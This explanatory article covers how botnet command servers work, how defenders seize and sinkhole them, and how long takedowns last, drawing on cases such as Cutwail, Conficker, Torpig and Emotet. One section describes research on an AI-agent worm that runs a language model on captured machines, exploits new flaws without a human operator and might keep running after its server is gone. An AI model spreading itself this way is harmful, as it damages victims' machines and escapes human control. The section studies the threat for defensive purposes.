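# Command servers as the weak point of botnets, and whether self-directed AI copies would remove it

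## What a command server does for a botnet

A botnet is a set of infected machines that carry out orders from an operator. The machines, or bots, can be office computers, servers, home routers or cameras, and many of their owners never learn of the infection. Operators use them to send spam, steal data and flood websites with traffic until they fail. In the classic design, the bots fetch instructions and new code from a command server (also called a "command-and-control server", C&C or C2). An operator who loses this server can no longer reach the bots, so defenders have concentrated on it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, note that research on fighting botnets has dealt mostly with disrupting the link between operators and bots, and much less with cleaning the infected machines.

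A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. A worm can infect the machines that a command server then directs as a botnet, though some worms follow fixed rules and need no orders after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses captured machines to run a language model, the sort of AI behind chatbots, and works out an attack for each new target without a human operator. How much such a worm gains by having no command server depends on what the server does for a botnet.

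### One bot, from infection to first order

Cutwail was among the world's largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012, and at its peak in May 2009 it sent an estimated 46.5% of all spam. Researchers have also studied it from the operator's side. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes 16 Cutwail servers that Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained from hosting companies in August 2010, of which 13 were command servers and three were for development. For *Master of Puppets* (2015), Saito and Stringhini worked through Cutwail's server source code, nearly 14,000 uncommented lines, and ran their own copy of the server in a closed laboratory network.

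A Cutwail infection typically began with a malicious email attachment or web page, which installed a loader named Pushdo, a small program that fetched other programs. Pushdo contacted its own server and downloaded the Cutwail spam engine, a list of the internet addresses of Cutwail's command servers, and a component that hid the infection. Once the engine started, the machine was a spam bot with nothing to send, so it contacted an address from the list and waited.

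The bot has to make first contact with the server because firewalls generally stop an operator from reaching into an infected machine, as *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (2022) explains. Every bot therefore needs a built-in way of finding the server, and anyone who captures a bot and takes it apart can find the server too.

A new Cutwail bot gave its identity number as zero in its first message to the server. The zero marked the machine as new, so the server assigned it the next free number and recorded its address and the time of contact in a database. If a spam campaign was running, the server then sent the bot a message template, a dictionary of 71,377 entries for making up senders' names, settings for timing and errors, and a batch of target addresses, 1,000 by default. After working through the batch, the bot contacted the server again to report the results and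 collect more.

### The jobs of the server

Saito and Stringhini reduce the server's work to three operations that any spam botnet needs: sending instructions, keeping in touch with the bots, and receiving their reports. For botnets in general, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into locating bots, giving tasks, updating code and collecting data, because losing some of these functions harms a botnet more than losing others.

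Cutwail's bots found their command server through a fixed list of numerical addresses. Other botnets use domain names, the readable names (such as example.org) that the internet's directory translates into numerical addresses. If a server fails, the operator can point the same name at a new machine. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, built one of the largest botnets ever seen. Each of its bots computed 250 new names every day and tried them, and the operators needed to register only one of those names.

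The server also has to keep track of its bots. Cutwail's database had 34 tables, and the one for bots held each machine's number, its address, the dates of its first and latest contact, and its spamming record. The operators still had an incomplete view, because a bot could contact several servers and receive a different number from each, so adding up the servers' records would not have given the size of the botnet. Stone-Gross and colleagues counted internet addresses instead and found an average of 121,336 online per day.

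Cutwail's server could send its bots nine types of reply, including commands to sleep, fetch work, restart, update, and accept a template. It removed target addresses from its list as it assigned them, so that two bots wouldn't work through the same ones. When the list was empty, it stopped sending work and waited for the last reports. The bots never chose recipients, and they composed messages only by filling gaps in the template.

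Cutwail's operators rented it out to clients. Bots working for the slowest client sent an average of 2,571 messages a day each, while those working for the busiest sent 341,980. If every batch had the default 1,000 addresses and each address got one message, a slow bot would have needed new work from the command server after about nine hours and a fast one after about four minutes.

Updating matters more over months than from hour to hour. Each request from a Cutwail bot included the versions of its program and settings, so the server could identify machines that were out of date. An update can also give the same infected machines a new purpose. Conficker had done little with its enormous reach until April 2009, when its bots installed a new version that sold fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

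Data flows back along the same channel. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014), in *Command & Control*, define the command step of an attack as one in which further instructions go in and stolen information comes out. Cutwail's bots mostly sent back delivery reports, which used 17 codes to record what happened to each message. A spam operator depends on such reports to tell which bots and addresses to stop using. About 13% of Cutwail's bots were on at least one public blacklist within an hour of coming online, and about 75% within six hours; the server gave blacklisted bots no work. Mail servers accepted only some 30% of the messages, and more than half of the failures came from addresses that did not exist.

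When the purpose is espionage, the intruder is after the data in the return traffic. This is one reason Gardiner and colleagues recommend intervening at the command channel. An organisation that blocks it may keep its secrets even though the intruder's program is already inside. Studying the channel can also reveal what data has left, where it went, and sometimes who took it.

The Cutwail servers also gave paying clients a web interface, in Russian or English, for setting up their own campaigns, along with a manual and a support team. The same core accounts appeared in every database, so Stone-Gross and colleagues concluded that one group had set up the servers and rented them out. The databases recorded 87.7 billion messages sent in less than four weeks of that summer. Losing a server therefore cut off customers and records as well as orders to the bots.

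### When the orders stop

Taking down the command server leaves the bot installed on the infected machine. The bot still starts when the machine does, and what it does next depends on how much of its functionality was built into it rather than kept on the server.

A Cutwail bot that lost its server could finish its batch, but judging by the server code, it would then have had no text and no recipients. Unless another server on its list answered, it could only keep calling. Conficker's bots ended up in a similar state on a far larger scale. Defenders took control of the domain names and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server of their own that received the bots' calls, and the operators eventually gave up. Asghari and colleagues write that the bots "basically remain waiting". Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, and cleanup seemed to be going more slowly than the replacement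 of computers running Windows XP. Idle bots are still a risk because the machines stay vulnerable, and the study found Conficker infections overlapping with those of GameoverZeus, a separate botnet.

Other malware keeps spreading while it waits for commands. In 2020 a China-linked group, Mustang Panda, released a version of the spying program PlugX that travels on USB drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the program contacts its server and waits for commands while infecting any other flash drive plugged into the computer. It does not need the server to spread. The operators had abandoned the server by September 2023, when Aimé and Meslay, then researchers at the security company Sekoia, acquired its IP address for $7. Over the next six months, about 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, with between 90,000 and 100,000 doing so on a given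 day. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* suggests that the operators may have left because the worm had spread too widely for one server to manage.

The same article gives Sekoia's estimate of 20,000 new infections a day, though caution about that number is reasonable.

The worm doesn't assign identifiers to the computers it infects, so a computer looks like a new victim when its internet provider changes its address. A daily total near 100,000 is also hard to reconcile with 20,000 actual new infections a day, unless almost as many machines drop out. The worm certainly kept spreading without its operators, though.

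The infected machines still accepted commands. Whoever held the server's address could send them, so control lost by one operator can pass to another, friendly or not. Removing the infection took a separate effort. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, working with Sekoia and French police, had used the program's own deletion command on about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, under nine court warrants. The command cleans the computer but leaves the flash drive infected.

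The third possibility is that bots go on carrying out their last orders. The best evidence for this comes from Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. Its bots passed orders to one another but still depended on an operator for anything new. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the malware down on the devices it reached. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen report that an average of 12,501 hosts a day were still infected over ten months of 2025.

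Half of the tracked Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours. The number of infected devices held steady because the malware kept finding more to infect without needing orders, and it could even grow. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September, probably because old, unprotected devices had come online. But the botnet was not being updated. The same five sets of instructions circulated throughout, and the two most common still directed bots to report to a web address that appears to be offline. No new version of the code appeared, and the newest security flaw Mozi exploits dates from 2022.

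### Machines that could decide for themselves

Mozi no longer has anyone to notice that its methods are ageing and write new ones. That was the operator's job, and an AI agent might take it over. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a command line, and chooses its own steps towards a goal. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on sufficiently powerful hardware. An agent copy is one running instance of an agent, with its own memory and surroundings.

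Guan and colleagues used a model whose weights are public, so no AI company could block the worm's access to it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33. It also read published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, which Mozi's bots cannot do. However, the network was vulnerable by design and the researchers did not attempt stealth, so the experiment is better evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can survive against defenders who are looking for it.

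*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* infers that a sufficiently spread-out worm of this type might keep running after its attacker or first server is gone, though separating networks, revoking stolen passwords and patching would still block its paths. If so, agent copies could do without the server for tasks and updates, the two jobs whose loss left Conficker waiting and Mozi frozen. But Cutwail's server also kept thousands of machines from duplicating one another's work and kept them all working for the same people. Copies that decide for themselves would have no server to do either job. Whether they would remove the weak point of botnets therefore depends on their ability to find the computing power they need, divide the work and hold to a common goal with nobody directing them.

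## How command servers are seized and redirected

Defenders take down a botnet by exploiting each bot's built-in way of finding its command server. They work out where the bots look for the server, obtain legal authority over those domain names or servers, and get registries and hosting firms to shut them off or hand them over. They may then direct the bots' connections to their own server, use those connections to count and warn victims, and sometimes send a command that disables the malware.

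### Finding the servers

Researchers often start by running a captured bot in a closed environment to see what it contacts. This reveals the server's address, but Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues point out in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that it gives little idea of how many other bots there are or what they have stolen.

The address a bot contacts may also be several servers removed from the operator. Emotet was a botnet that other criminals hired to install malware, as Riehle notes in *EMOTET Disrupted*. The FBI agent Newman (2021) describes its three layers of servers in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. Each bot held a list of dozens of first-layer servers and tried them in turn, roughly every fifteen minutes. These were typically hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware of the hack. They forwarded traffic to a second layer and then a third,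 which the operators rented and where they kept their control panels. Seizing a first-layer server would have removed only one relay among dozens. By January 2021, police outside the United States had gained access to some of the servers in the upper two layers and used them to identify the internet addresses of about 1.6 million infected computers.

Police sometimes first learn of a botnet from someone outside law enforcement. A security researcher reported a botnet hosted in the Netherlands to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which passed the report to the police (NCSC, 2026). The police found 200 servers controlling at least 17 million infected devices, or about 85,000 devices per server.

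### Shutting off names and machines

A hosting firm runs a command server's machine, while a registrar sells its domain name and a registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. Investigators can go after either the machine or the name, and criminal groups differ in how much they rely on each. In November 2026, police acted against three malware operations as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that help ransomware gangs get into networks. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that Gootloader lost 218 domains but only 14 servers, while StealC lost 102 servers.

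In the United States, authorities usually use a seizure warrant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* describes two warrants that covered five domains used by LummaC2, a service for stealing information from infected computers. Larger takedowns need similar legal powers in several countries at once.

One such operation took place on 19 March 2026, against the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and home routers, and their operators sold access to customers who wanted to flood websites with traffic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts some of the attacks at about 30 terabits per second, a record. Some of the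 traffic had hit addresses belonging to the US Defense Department. The department's investigators executed warrants against US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, while Canadian and German police ran their own operations against both the operators and the servers. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the company Synthient had already slowed KimWolf somewhat in January by publishing the weakness the botnet used to spread, although rival botnets copied the method.

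Private companies supplied much of the evidence and carried out some of the disruption. The Hacker News reports that XLab, a security research group, contributed digital fingerprints of malware samples, the decrypted settings of command servers and screenshots of attacks. Lumen, a network company, said it had "null-routed" nearly 1,000 command servers used by Aisuru and then Kimwolf, which means that its network discards any traffic addressed to them. A network company can do this without access to the server or knowing who rents it, but null-routing stops only the traffic that crosses that company's network. Defenders also learn less than they would from a sinkhole, because no server answers the bots.

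A hosting firm can take a botnet's command servers offline, as one did in the Dutch case. According to the Dutch statement carried by Blik op Nieuws in *Politie en NCSC halen groot botnetwerk offline*, police in The Hague seized several servers for investigation, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline because criminals were using it. TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities* instead reports that the authorities seized all 200 servers. The NCSC did not name the botnet, but NL Times, in *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026), identified it as Asocks, a service that sells customers the use of other people's internet connections.

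"Bulletproof" hosts make a business of ignoring complaints. Part of StealC's infrastructure ran at one of them, Virtualine/Omegatech, which German and Dutch police shut down in late October 2026, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*.

### Answering the bots: Torpig

With a registry's help, defenders can redirect a botnet's domain name instead of just disabling it. They change its DNS record to point to a sinkhole, a server they control, and the bots then contact that server without any change to the infected machines. Stone-Gross and colleagues got Torpig's bots to contact their server in early 2009 by buying domain names that the botnet's operators had neglected to register.

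The Torpig botnet stole passwords, bank details and credit card numbers. Each bot found its command server using a domain-generation algorithm, a rule for computing a changing list of domain names where the server might be. Every bot computed the same weekly name from the date and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of these gave a valid answer, the bot tried a name that changed daily, and then a short fixed list. A botnet built this way survives the loss of a name because its bots move on to the next one, but anyone who takes a bot apart and works out the rule can also compute the future names.

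Torpig's operators usually registered the weekly .com domain, and sometimes the .net one too, but not far in advance. The researchers bought both domains for the three weeks starting on 25 January. They turned on their server six days early, and 359 infected machines contacted it immediately, probably because the machines' clocks were wrong.

Any bot that got no valid reply from the researchers' first two names would have moved on to the .biz names, which the criminals already held. The researchers' server therefore acknowledged every delivery in the format the bots required. Torpig's protections were weak enough for the researchers to forge this reply, and the bots accepted the server as genuine. The researchers also expected trouble from people who mistook them for criminals, so they used two registrars and two hosting firms with a reputation for ignoring complaints. On 31 January, an abuse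 complaint led to the suspension of their .com domain, but the .net domain kept the bots connected.

Torpig reached its victims through Mebroot, separate malware that contacted its own servers every two hours. The takeover ended after ten days, on 4 February, when Mebroot's operators used it to distribute a new version of Torpig with a different rule for generating domain names. Mebroot encrypted its traffic, which no public tool could read, and the researchers had never controlled that channel or the web pages that spread the infection. They estimated that 49,294 machines became infected during the takeover.

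### Conficker and the defender's sum

Registering one name a week was enough to capture Torpig because all its bots computed the same names in the same order. Newer versions of the Conficker worm made this much harder by raising the daily list from 250 names to 50,000 and adding some randomness. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering every name would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year at the prices of the time, which were $5 to $10 per name per year. The operator could add thousands more names with a small change to the code.

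Blocking most of the names doesn't help much either. Suppose that each bot tries 500 of the day's 50,000 names, chosen at random. The chance that it tries any particular name is 500/50,000, or 1%. If defenders miss one name and the operator registers it, about 1% of the bots will reach the operator that day. If they miss *m* names and the operator registers them all, a bot stays out of reach only if it happens to try none of them, which has a probability of about (0.99)^*m*. So the share of bots that get through is approximately

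1 − (0.99)^*m*.

If defenders miss ten names, about 10% of the bots will reach one of them within a day. With a hundred missed names the share rises to 63%, and with three hundred to 95%. Three hundred names are only 0.6% of the list, so defenders could block 99.4% of it and still lose nearly all the bots in a day.

The calculation assumes that the operator finds and registers every gap. Random choice also limits the operator, who can reach only 1% of the bots through a single name. But if the bots choose afresh each day, the operator could again reach about 63% of them by registering one missed name a day for a hundred days. A bot needs only one contact to receive an update with a new rule, and such an update ended the Torpig takeover.

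Counting bots is much easier than containing them, so defenders can use a sinkhole to measure a botnet even when they have no hope of cutting it off. By the same formula, a defender who held 100 of the day's domain names would receive connections from about 63% of the bots, at a cost of $500 to $1,000 a day.

To cut Conficker off, defenders needed to control the names without buying them. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and internet registries formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. Its members computed the names in advance, and registries blocked them or pointed them at sinkholes. Stone-Gross and colleagues had argued for this kind of cooperation because registrars were in the best position to act but, with few exceptions, lacked the resources, incentives or culture to do so. Nearly all of the registries had to take part. If one registry responsible for a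 hundredth of the list, 500 names a day, had refused, more than 99% of the bots could have got through. The group largely succeeded, as the long survival of Conficker's idle bots suggests, but it needed an unusual amount of cooperation to counter a change that had been easy for the worm's creators to make.

### Counting and warning the victims

A sinkhole records the internet address of each machine that contacts it, but the number of addresses can be much larger than the number of infected machines. Torpig offered a rare chance to compare the two, because its bots also sent an identification number derived mainly from the computer's hard disk. During the ten days, about 182,800 infected machines contacted the researchers' server from 1,247,642 addresses.

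To reach the lower figure, Stone-Gross and colleagues first counted identification numbers, which gave 180,835. Some machines shared a number, so the researchers also compared details such as the operating system and language settings, which raised the total to 182,914. They then subtracted 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers or to people probing the server out of curiosity, leaving 182,800.

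Most of the gap arose because, as with PlugX, internet providers change their customers' addresses. One infected machine had 694 addresses in ten days, and 706 machines had more than a hundred each. Because providers' practices varied by country, Germany had about 13 addresses per infected machine and the United States about three. Counting addresses would have put Italy and Germany at the top of the list of victims, although the United States had the most infected machines.

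Counting addresses can also underestimate infections, because many computers in a home or office may share one public address. About 79% of Torpig's bots sat behind a shared connection, firewall or similar arrangement, and in one group of these the researchers found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses. For Torpig as a whole, though, changing addresses had the larger effect, so the address count was too high. The count also becomes a worse estimate of infections the longer a sinkhole runs. More than three-quarters of the new Torpig bots appeared within the first 48 hours, while new addresses kept arriving at an average of 4,690 an hour.

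No single correction would work for every botnet, since the ratio depends on the countries involved, the length of observation and the kind of device. This makes the totals that police announce hard to compare. For Gootloader, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) gives at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018, whereas German investigators, in Presse Augsburg's account of the same operation, spoke of millions since 2020. Both could be true, because the US number is a minimum, but each would give a reader a very different idea of the botnet's size. The Dutch figure of 17 million needs the same caution unless it is based on something better than addresses. Daily counts reduce the problem. Lumen saw an average of more than 150,000 JackSkid victims a day in early March 2026 and more than 100,000 for Mossad, far below the three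 million devices attributed to the four botnets together.

Addresses are more useful for warning people. A defender who sees an address usually can't tell whose computer is behind it, but the internet provider can if it also knows when the connection was made, so defenders warn victims through intermediaries. After the Gootloader operation, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, worked with internet providers and computer emergency teams to identify and help the victims. In the Emotet case, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers about compromised addresses on their networks, and authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

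Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame* gives an example of the message a hosting firm might send its customers after such a notice. The message is about SocGholish, malware that stole administrators' logins for websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program. In it, the firm lists each site's address, login page, username and mostly hidden password, and asks the owner to change the password, remove unfamiliar accounts and install updates. The malware goes away only if someone acts on the message.

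### Changing the victim's machine

Defenders can avoid that dependence by removing the malware themselves, as the operation against Gootloader did on the machines that spread the infection. Gootloader's operators had planted fake legal documents on hacked websites, and visitors who downloaded them infected their own computers. With court authorisation, US agencies and their partners removed the malware from more than 100 servers, some of which hosted such sites. Europol reported that the operation as a whole cleaned 681 websites. This stopped those sites from infecting more visitors. For people whose computers already had Gootloader, the announced help was notification and assistance with cleanup.

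Police can also reach the victims' computers, as they did with Emotet. Its bots looked for their first-layer servers by numerical address, so there was no domain name to redirect, but they regularly downloaded updates. In January 2021, a foreign police force with access to the upper layers replaced the update file with its own. Bots that fetched the file received new encryption keys and a list of police servers in place of the criminals' list. From then on, they contacted the police servers, which recorded their addresses and passed nothing on. The method depended on bots installing whatever their server gave them, so it would not work on an AI agent that fetched no orders or updates.

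Only computers that were switched on and asked for the update could receive it. By 19 February, about 2,000 in the United States had received it. The police had identified over 45,000 apparently infected computers there, but they identified them by address, and as with Torpig, that total may not match the number of computers. Newman wrote that thousands of computers known to have been infected had yet to receive the update. The update also did not remove ransomware or other programs that Emotet had already installed.

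The legal difference between redirecting bots and changing them depends on whose property is affected. A warrant for a domain or a rented server concerns something criminals are using for a crime. Redirecting the domain changes where an infected computer connects but leaves its software unchanged. A replacement file runs on the computer of a victim, who is not a suspect and may not know about the infection. The FBI obtained warrants to cover Emotet's update in the United States, even though the file's main purpose was to redirect the bots.

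The FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal rules of criminal procedure, which allows a single magistrate judge to authorise remote searches of computers in five or more districts if someone has damaged them in violation of computer fraud law. The warrant let officers copy or seize Emotet's encryption keys, its server lists and the routing information needed to tell whether the criminals still controlled a machine. Officers could not collect the content of a computer's communications, or alter its files or software beyond the changes set out in the affidavit. Each authorisation was brief, and the application of 22 February, which followed three earlier warrants, asked for fourteen days. Foreign police had placed the file, but Newman sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution" because a court might regard the operation as a joint one.

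Recording the bots' calls raised a separate legal issue. Officials planned to seek pen-trap orders for any police servers in the United States. These orders allow the authorities to record where communications come from and go to, but not what they contain. The Torpig researchers' sinkhole had received the stolen data itself, including the details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers kept this data so that they could work with internet providers and law enforcement to notify the victims. They decided against sending the bots a blank settings file, which might have stopped Torpig from targeting particular banks, because they could not predict what it would do to a critical machine, such as a hospital server.

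Police accepted that kind of risk with Emotet's final update. The police file triggered an uninstall routine at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021, by each computer's own clock. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, led the action, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, and SecurityWeek put the number of computers at roughly one million. According to slides by Bertram, from the cybercrime office of the Frankfurt public prosecutor, the police file stopped Emotet's processes and prevented them from starting again but left the original program in quarantine on the computer, so "uninstall" slightly overstates the result.

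Critics in Germany welcomed the operation's result but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers. A 2026 bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, would give the BKA and the federal police explicit authority to ward off cyberattacks.

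## How long takedowns last

Emotet was uninstalled from infected machines in April 2021, but by November new copies were arriving on machines infected with TrickBot, another botnet. TrickBot had survived an attempt by Microsoft and the US military to disable it a year earlier. The FBI took over Qakbot's servers in August 2023 and sent its bots an uninstaller, but Qakbot emails were circulating again by December. In 2025, US prosecutors charged Qakbot's alleged leader, who was still free in Russia, and accused him of carrying on with other methods.

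A takedown can cut the operator off from the infected machines, and the operator may then build a replacement or go to prison. Announcements are usually about the machines, but whether the botnet stays down depends largely on the operator. Few studies have followed botnets long enough to show whether they return.

### What the seizures missed

An operator hardly needs to rebuild if defenders miss part of the botnet. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues checked three Microsoft takedowns for such gaps in *Beheading Hydras* (2013). They started with the domain names in the court papers and used an internet provider's records to find other names that had pointed to the same servers in the previous week. Innocent websites can share a server with a botnet, so they picked out the names that known malware had contacted and, separately, those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious.

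They then compared how often machines looked up each group of names. Their "takedown improvement ratio" divides a group's median daily lookups by the median for the names that the takedown disabled or redirected. A ratio well above one suggests that the takedown missed a lot of traffic.

| Takedown | Ratio for names used by known malware | Ratio for names rated probably malicious | Fallback built into the malware |
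|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | Peer-to-peer |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 | None found |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | None found |

The 3322.org operation, aimed at a botnet called Nitol, had the largest gaps. Microsoft took control of the whole domain, redirected the subdomains it considered malicious and let the others work normally. Many of the botnet-related names were outside 3322.org. Any malicious subdomains that Microsoft failed to recognise kept working, now on a professionally run name service.

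Nadji and colleagues judged the takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, largely successful. Lookups of the seized names stopped on the day of the takedown, and most of the remaining suspicious traffic seems to have involved a name they could not tie to Kelihos. But new variants appeared soon afterwards, and the researchers think the old malware's peer-to-peer fallback may have helped the botnet recover. They examined only 14 days around each takedown, so their ratios measure how complete each takedown was, not how long it lasted.

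The same researchers examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Of those 42, 25 had no fallback in their code and 17 had a limited list of spare names. The other three used a domain-generation algorithm or peer-to-peer connections. These results are encouraging for defenders, but running a captured bot can't show what its operator will do after losing the server.

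### The following months

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations from October 2015 to September 2016. It used download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec, sampled one day a week. The records covered 81.5 million downloads and showed which servers the malware came from and which programs had fetched it.

In August 2015, police arrested one of the operators of Dridex, a botnet that stole banking details, and a 60-day sinkhole operation began in October. The number of servers and domains distributing Dridex still rose until the end of February. Ife and colleagues suggest that the sinkhole may have missed backup servers, or that the operators expanded in anticipation or retaliation. They also note that the servers distributing Dridex may not have been the ones giving orders to its bots. If so, the sinkhole could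 have cut off many existing bots while the operators went on infecting new machines.

Server activity for Dorkbot, a family of worms, dropped sharply but briefly after a sinkhole and seizure operation in December 2015. Activity had been erratic before the operation too, and the researchers saw no lasting effect.

The largest fall came after Russian authorities arrested operators of Dyre, another program for stealing banking details, in November 2015. Dyre relied on a separate program, Upatre, to install it, and Upatre's activity fell rapidly over the next few weeks. The researchers are cautious about the cause because they could not establish what the two operations shared. They also saw too little of Dyre to measure what happened to it. By April 2016, Upatre was using more domains again and had changed its methods, so somebody was still maintaining it. On a single day that month, the researchers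 found 139 related names that a domain-generation algorithm had probably produced.

Three operations are too few to compare sinkholes with arrests. Ife and colleagues also describe a broader 2015 study, in which Edwards and colleagues modelled how much spam left individual internet providers before and after takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included a seizure tended to last longer. Seizures may work better because they deprive operators of equipment and records, but police may also reserve them for cases they have prepared more thoroughly.

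### Keeping the names

Defenders also have to keep control of the domains they seize, sometimes for years, because bots can keep trying to contact them long after the takedown. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement*, Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced 625,692 seized domains through six years of name records and registration data. The domains had been used for many kinds of crime, though about two-thirds appeared to come from domain-generation algorithms.

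By May 2018, about 56% of the seized domains were available for anyone to buy. Of those seized in the most recent ten months, 14% were already back on the market. Microsoft kept domains for three years on average, while registrars kept them for about one.

Even domains that defenders meant to keep were sometimes poorly protected. The researchers were able to take over one that the FBI had seized because its DNS record still pointed to a cloud service the agency no longer used. The Conficker Working Group let the names of three of its sinkhole servers expire in February 2011, and strangers bought them. In July 2018, almost 30,000 Conficker domains still pointed to those names, so whoever owned the names could control where the domains' traffic went.

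Alowaisheq and colleagues confirmed only two cases in which a seized domain had returned to bad use, an illicit pharmacy and a hacking group's website. Their test was strict and relied on archived web pages, which would rarely exist for a command server. Old Conficker domain names are also less useful to an attacker than a fixed server address, since the bots compute new names each day. The researchers found a weakness in how defenders manage domains, but little evidence that botnet operators use it to recover their machines.

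### Aisuru and Kimwolf

These two botnets recovered mainly because their operators kept working. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (January 2026) reported that Lumen had blocked more than 550 of their command servers in four months. The total had reached nearly 1,000 by the March seizures. The operators had presumably been replacing servers as Lumen blocked them.

They also redesigned the malware. Domain takedowns had disrupted Kimwolf twice in December 2025. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, its developers built three layers of methods for finding command servers into the seventh version so that it could survive such takedowns.

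The international operation of 19 March did more damage, but Aisuru survived it. The security company Bitsight tracked the botnet from February to June 2026 and reported in *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* that the seizures had significantly disrupted it and forced its operators to concentrate their command servers. The operators also changed tactics, for instance by targeting a debugging feature left open on some smart televisions and streaming boxes, and they were still adapting the botnet three months after the takedown.

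In May, Canadian police also arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, a 23-year-old man from Ottawa, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* reports that US authorities had charged him on 10 April with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a sentence of up to ten years. He had earlier told the journalist Brian Krebs that someone was impersonating him, The Hacker News notes. Investigators also suspected a second person, in Germany. Bitsight's tracking covers Aisuru and ends about a month after the arrest, so it cannot show whether the arrest stopped Kimwolf.

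### Why some botnets stay down

The Kelihos botnet returned after repeated takedowns. Its operator, Peter Levashov, built a second version after the 2011 takedown, and a third appeared soon after researchers took over the second in March 2012. Kelihos ended only in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested Levashov and US authorities redirected its bots around the same time. The earlier takedowns had taken infected machines away from Levashov but left him free to infect more.

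How long a takedown lasts depends on whether anyone is left with the skill, money and motive to rebuild the botnet. Arresting such a person can prevent that, but arresting just anyone involved is not enough. Dridex's remaining operators could carry on after losing a colleague, and Upatre began spreading in new ways after the Dyre arrests. Operators can also lose interest, as Conficker's did when they eventually gave up.

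Conficker also shows that defenders can cut an operator off from infected machines for years without an arrest. This did nothing to stop the same people from starting something else, so a long interruption of one botnet is easier to achieve than a lasting reduction in crime.

Markovic (2026), in *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies disrupted the Sality botnet, which had infected more than 15,000 machines to steal cryptocurrency. The operation cut the machines off from new malicious programs, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that defenders still had to identify and clean the infected machines. The operation took place in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will rebuild the botnet.

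Overall, removing the operator explains lasting success better than removing the machines does. But the evidence comes mostly from a handful of cases, and police often seize servers and arrest people in the same campaign, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Whether takedowns are worthwhile

Because many botnets return, critics ask whether the gains from takedowns justify the damage to bystanders. Defenders who want to catch every malicious name must target a broad set of names. The broadest set in the 3322.org study received 655 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft redirected, but only about 6% of its names met the researchers' test for being probably malicious. Seizing the whole set would have disrupted many legitimate sites.

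Takedowns can also interfere with other defenders. When Microsoft acted against Zeus, fewer lookups reached another organisation's sinkhole, which suggested that the two organisations were competing for the same domains. Microsoft had also started redirecting domains before the date in the court order, and had apparently included some that the order did not list. Nadji and colleagues complain that the courts sealed the orders in all three cases they studied, so outsiders could not check them beforehand. They propose a procedure like the one for trademark disputes over domain names, with independent arbitrators and a shared place to coordinate.

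Some critics suspect that companies carry out takedowns partly for publicity. Motives are hard to establish, but publicity favours early claims of success, because a takedown makes news on the day its effect is greatest. FastNetMon ran a headline about the likely end of Aisuru, but the botnet was still active when Bitsight finished tracking it five months later.

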